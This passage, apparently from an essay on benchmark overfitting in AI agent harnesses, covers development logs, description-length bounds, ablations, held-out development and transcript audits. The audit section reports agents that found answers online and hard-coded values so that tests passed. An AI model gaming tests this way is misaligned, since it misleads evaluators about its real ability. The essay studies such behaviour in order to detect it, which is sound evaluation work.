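| Which games, logs and other harnesses the developer looked at | Find games that had no influence on the design |
| The date on which the developer froze the harness | Treat any game released later as new |

Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities face a similar problem, because they adjust prompts and tools until a model does its best. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, warns that such adjustment can cause overfitting. It recommends documenting what the evaluators changed in each round, why, and how the results changed.

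The record should include failed and abandoned runs and state in advance how the developer will treat crashes. A developer who decides case by case which crashed runs to repeat, after seeing the scores, has one more way to select a lucky result. Wang and colleagues counted every crashed run in their Terminal-Bench experiments as a failure.

The freeze date is the easiest part to prove. A developer can publish the code, or a cryptographic hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the files), on a site that records the time. But the model must also stay the same. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) that Together AI, which hosts models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day that version was released and kept the old name. Anyone who ran a frozen harness with R1 through Together AI before and after that day was testing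 two different models.

Running saved versions of a harness on new games can show whether later changes improved only the public score, which testing the final version alone cannot. Suppose versions 5, 10, 20 and 40 score 50, 60, 68 and 74 on the public games, and 45, 53, 54 and 52 on a set of new ones. The changes after version 10 then raised the public score by 14 points but barely changed the score on new games. If two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.9 across games, a comparison on 25 new games can reliably detect a difference of about 9 points between them, so the test is better at measuring the combined effect of many edits than the effect of one.

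A development log depends on the developer's honesty, because anyone can run the public games on their own computer and leave the run out of the log. Logs from automatic harness evolution are easier to trust because a program writes them. The loop that Wang and colleagues used stores each harness with its results and original transcripts, so that people can check the summaries against the transcripts.

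### Correcting for the number of attempts

Suppose a log lists 30 variants whose per-game scores have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and the best variant averaged 72 on the public games. By the earlier calculation, choosing the best of 30 equally good variants at that correlation adds about 4.6 points, so a fairer estimate for the winner is about 67. If the developer had reported only three finalists, the correction would have been 1.9 points.

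The correction assumes that all the variants were equally good, so it is too large if some really were better. A reviewer with the full log can avoid this assumption by choosing the best variant on a random half of the games, scoring it on the other half, and repeating this with many different splits. The average drop in score from the first half to the second, scaled to 25 games, estimates how much luck in the final choice raised the score.

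Neither method covers the rest of the tuning. The thirtieth variant may exist only because of what the developer saw in the first 29. Dividing the scores afterwards does not remove that influence, because the developer had already read the logs from both halves. Gelman and Loken's objection about choices that nobody had to make also applies.

### Rip van Winkle's Razor

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, propose a measure of overfitting that does not depend on the number of attempts. They ask how long a description an expert would need from the developer to reproduce the result. Like the man in the story who slept for twenty years, the expert knows only what was known at an earlier date, in this case when the organisers created the test set. The description must therefore include anything in the method that came from the test data, so a short description limits how much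 the method can have been fitted to that data.

The mathematics is the same as for a list of harnesses fixed in advance. A description of b bits can take at most 2^b forms, so it can pick out at most 2^b harnesses. That list exists before anyone draws the test games, even if the developer later needs thousands of runs to find the best entry. With probability at least 1 − δ, the public score exceeds the true score by no more than

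√( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

where n is the number of games and scores run from 0 to 1.

This gives a useful bound on ImageNet. Arora and Zhang described a network, ResNet-152, in 426 bits. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the formula limits overfitting to about 5.5 percentage points. They used a sharper version, which takes advantage of the network's low error rate, to show that its true error is at most 7.39%, given a measured error of 4.49%.

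The description's length depends on what the expert already knows. "Train with momentum 0.9" takes few bits, because researchers understood momentum before ImageNet existed. Batch normalization, a later technique for keeping a network's internal values in a convenient range, takes about 100 bits, which Arora and Zhang count in full because the technique may have become popular by doing well on test sets like this one. They also assume the expert knows AlexNet, whose developers had worked mainly with an older dataset. If the expert doesn't know AlexNet, the description of ResNet-152 grows to 729 bits and the limit on its error rises to 8.49%.

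With 25 games the guarantee is much weaker. One of Arora and Zhang's methods counts 10 bits for each English word, which gives these margins for δ = 0.05:

| What the developer must tell the expert | Bits | Margin on 25 games |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 24 points |
| Which of three rules, all written before the games existed | 1.6 | 29 points |
| One word | 10 | 45 points |
| "Write a note whenever a move changes more than fifty cells" | 110 | 126 points |

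The last margin is wider than the whole scale, so tuning a single sentence removes any guarantee. Reducing the margin for one word to 5 points would take about 2,000 games.

A perfect score allows a somewhat better bound. If a harness's true average is μ, the chance that it gets full marks on 25 random games is at most μ²⁵. If the harness was chosen from 1,024 possible harnesses (10 bits) and gets full marks on all 25 games, we can be 95% confident that its true average is at least 67%. For the 110-bit rule, this minimum falls to 4%.

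These figures give only an upper bound on the damage. Most of the words in the fifty-cell rule may come from common sense, with only the threshold chosen to suit the games.

The measure can still rank harnesses by how much room they leave for tuning. An expert who already knew OpenAI's products would need only a few words of instruction to turn on the two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but would need pages to reproduce a harness with forty custom rules. Software that existed before the games adds nothing to the length of those instructions, so for a harness like NVIDIA's AVO, most of the length might come from the layer that connects it to ARC-AGI-3. Dated versions show which parts existed before the games.

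The ranking cannot distinguish Ana's harness from Ben's, because they have the same length even though only one was tuned. Also, the description given to the expert can leave out the model only if the model's training ended before the games came out. Claude Opus 5's training did not, so a full description would have to include whatever it learned about the public games, which nobody outside Anthropic can measure.

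### Removing one rule at a time

Arora and Zhang count only what the expert needs to reproduce the result, so a rule that doesn't affect the result adds nothing to their count. A tester can find such rules by removing each one in turn and running the games again.

The scores for individual games matter more here than the average. Suppose that removing either of two rules lowers the average across 25 games by 4 points. Without the first rule, one game falls from 100 to 0 and the other 24 stay the same. Without the second, 20 games lose 5 points each. If the public games were a random sample, the estimated benefit on similar games would be 4 points for each rule, but the standard error would be 4 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the first rule could be close to useless on other games.

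A rule that helps in only one game could be tuned to that game, but it could also be a sound rule for a rare problem, such as a tool that crashes on one kind of screen. A tester can look at the game and decide whether the problem is likely to recur. A rule that helps in most games isn't necessarily general either, since it could be a shortcut that works throughout the benchmark but not outside it.

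The test requires many runs because scores vary by chance. Given the variation between runs that Lehmann and Vahdati measured, a tester would need about 13 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. For a harness with 20 rules, that means 21 versions and 273 runs of all 25 games. Removing rules one at a time can also mislead when two of them do the same job, because the score stays the same until both are gone.

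A developer who deletes every rule that seemed not to help has, of course, tuned the harness to the public games once more.

### Repeating development with games withheld

A more direct experiment tests the development process itself:

1. Divide the 25 public games at random into five groups of five.
2. Withhold one group. Starting from the base harness, develop a new one on the other 20 games, and choose the final version using only those.
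3. Freeze it and run it on all 25 games.
4. Start again from the base harness with a different group withheld, until every group has had its turn.

Each game then has four scores from harnesses whose developers had seen it and one from a harness whose developer had not. Suppose the base harness averages 40, and the developed harnesses average 70 on games their developers had seen and 61 on withheld games. The gain over the base harness is 30 points on seen games and 21 on withheld games, so 9 points came from working with those particular games.

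Both averages cover the same 25 games, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap between them, though it could explain a gap between public and hidden games. This comparison also improves on a fixed split such as Lehmann and Vahdati's, where scores on the five games that supplied feedback might have been easier to raise than scores on the other twenty. The 9-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points from variation between runs, and differences between the five harnesses add further uncertainty.

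The developer has to be an AI agent, since people cannot forget the games they have studied. With five rounds of revision, the experiment takes 500 plays for development and another 125 for the final scores. Developing one harness on all 25 games would take 125 plays. Wang and colleagues' split of Terminal-Bench amounts to one turn of the same design.

The main weakness is that the agent may already know the withheld games. Its training data may include the games' code, recordings of people playing them, or other teams' harnesses. It may also look up this material during development, unless the tester blocks such searches, as Wang and colleagues did for existing harnesses. The people who wrote the base harness and the agent's instructions may also have studied all 25 games.

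Such knowledge narrows the gap between the withheld games and the others, which hides tuning. A large gap is therefore good evidence of tuning, but a small gap is convincing evidence against it only if the agent's training ended before the games came out, the agent worked offline, and the base harness is older than the games.

The experiment also describes an average run of one process. It does not show how far a particular existing harness is tuned, and it provides little evidence about hidden games with different mechanics. The Duke trial came close to this design with human developers, but it lacks the published averages needed for the comparison.

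### Audits of code and transcripts

When nobody can repeat the development, reviewers can still read the record of what the harness and the agent did. Kapoor, Stroebl and their colleagues ran agents 21,730 times for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, using nine models on nine benchmarks at a cost of about $40,000. They then searched 2,184 of the transcripts with Docent, which uses a language model to look for behaviour the researchers described.

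The most serious discovery concerned TAU-bench, which tests customer service agents, in this case on airline bookings. The benchmark's official code repository includes an agent that reads worked examples from a file before it starts. Kapoor and colleagues found from the transcripts that this file contained tasks from the test set. They had spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and they discarded all of its results.

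This was explicit tuning, and anyone could have found it by comparing the file with the test tasks, but the researchers noticed it only after they had finished the runs. A content rule is of little use if everyone assumes that someone else has checked the official code.

The audit also found shortcuts that agents took by themselves. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the correct answers online in eight cases, either in the published dataset or in a paper. On two scientific programming benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests. Readers cannot tell these runs from legitimate ones by the score alone.

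It is less certain how far to trust a clean audit. People checked samples of the transcripts that Docent had flagged and agreed with it in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark. But those checks covered behaviour such as breaking instructions and verifying results, not the search for shortcuts. The researchers did not measure how many cases Docent missed, because that would have meant reading a large number of long transcripts.

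The fifty-cell rule would probably pass an audit of this kind. The transcripts would show an agent taking notes after large changes on the screen, which looks like sensible play. Transcripts of the development work would reveal more, especially if an AI did that work. They might show that the agent proposed the rule after failing one particular game, or that it tried thresholds of 30, 47 and 80 first.

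Published transcripts also let people recheck old results once they learn what to look for. NIST, the US standards agency, cites SWE-bench, whose public logs let outsiders work out how much agents had affected the leaderboard by reading later versions of the software. NIST adds that evaluators can publish transcripts for a representative subset of the tasks and keep the rest as a hidden test set.

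### Evaluators who separate development from testing

Some organisations that build harnesses to measure models avoid part of the problem by dividing their tasks into development and test sets beforehand. METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first run a new model on a small development set to choose a harness, which may be a simple loop or a commercial product such as Codex, and to fix failures that have little to do with the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before METR publishes a result.

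A fixed test set can still influence later work. METR uses its tasks for one model after another, and its staff see how each harness fails. To measure how much its own harness improvements had helped, METR used new tasks. According to its *autonomy evals guide*, the usual tasks had informed the design, so the harness might have overfitted to them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* has similar aims. Under the protocol, researchers set a proper baseline, run a pilot study, prevent test data from leaking into development and allow for differences between development and test tasks. They also report changes that did not help, which gives colleagues some of the information needed to count attempts. The institute's summary does not include a method for dividing the tasks.

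A developer could copy METR's arrangement on ARC-AGI-3 by setting aside ten public games before opening any of them. But the average score on ten games would have a standard error of about 11 points if scores varied as much as Claude Opus 4.8's did. Outsiders would also have to trust that the developer had left the ten games unopened.
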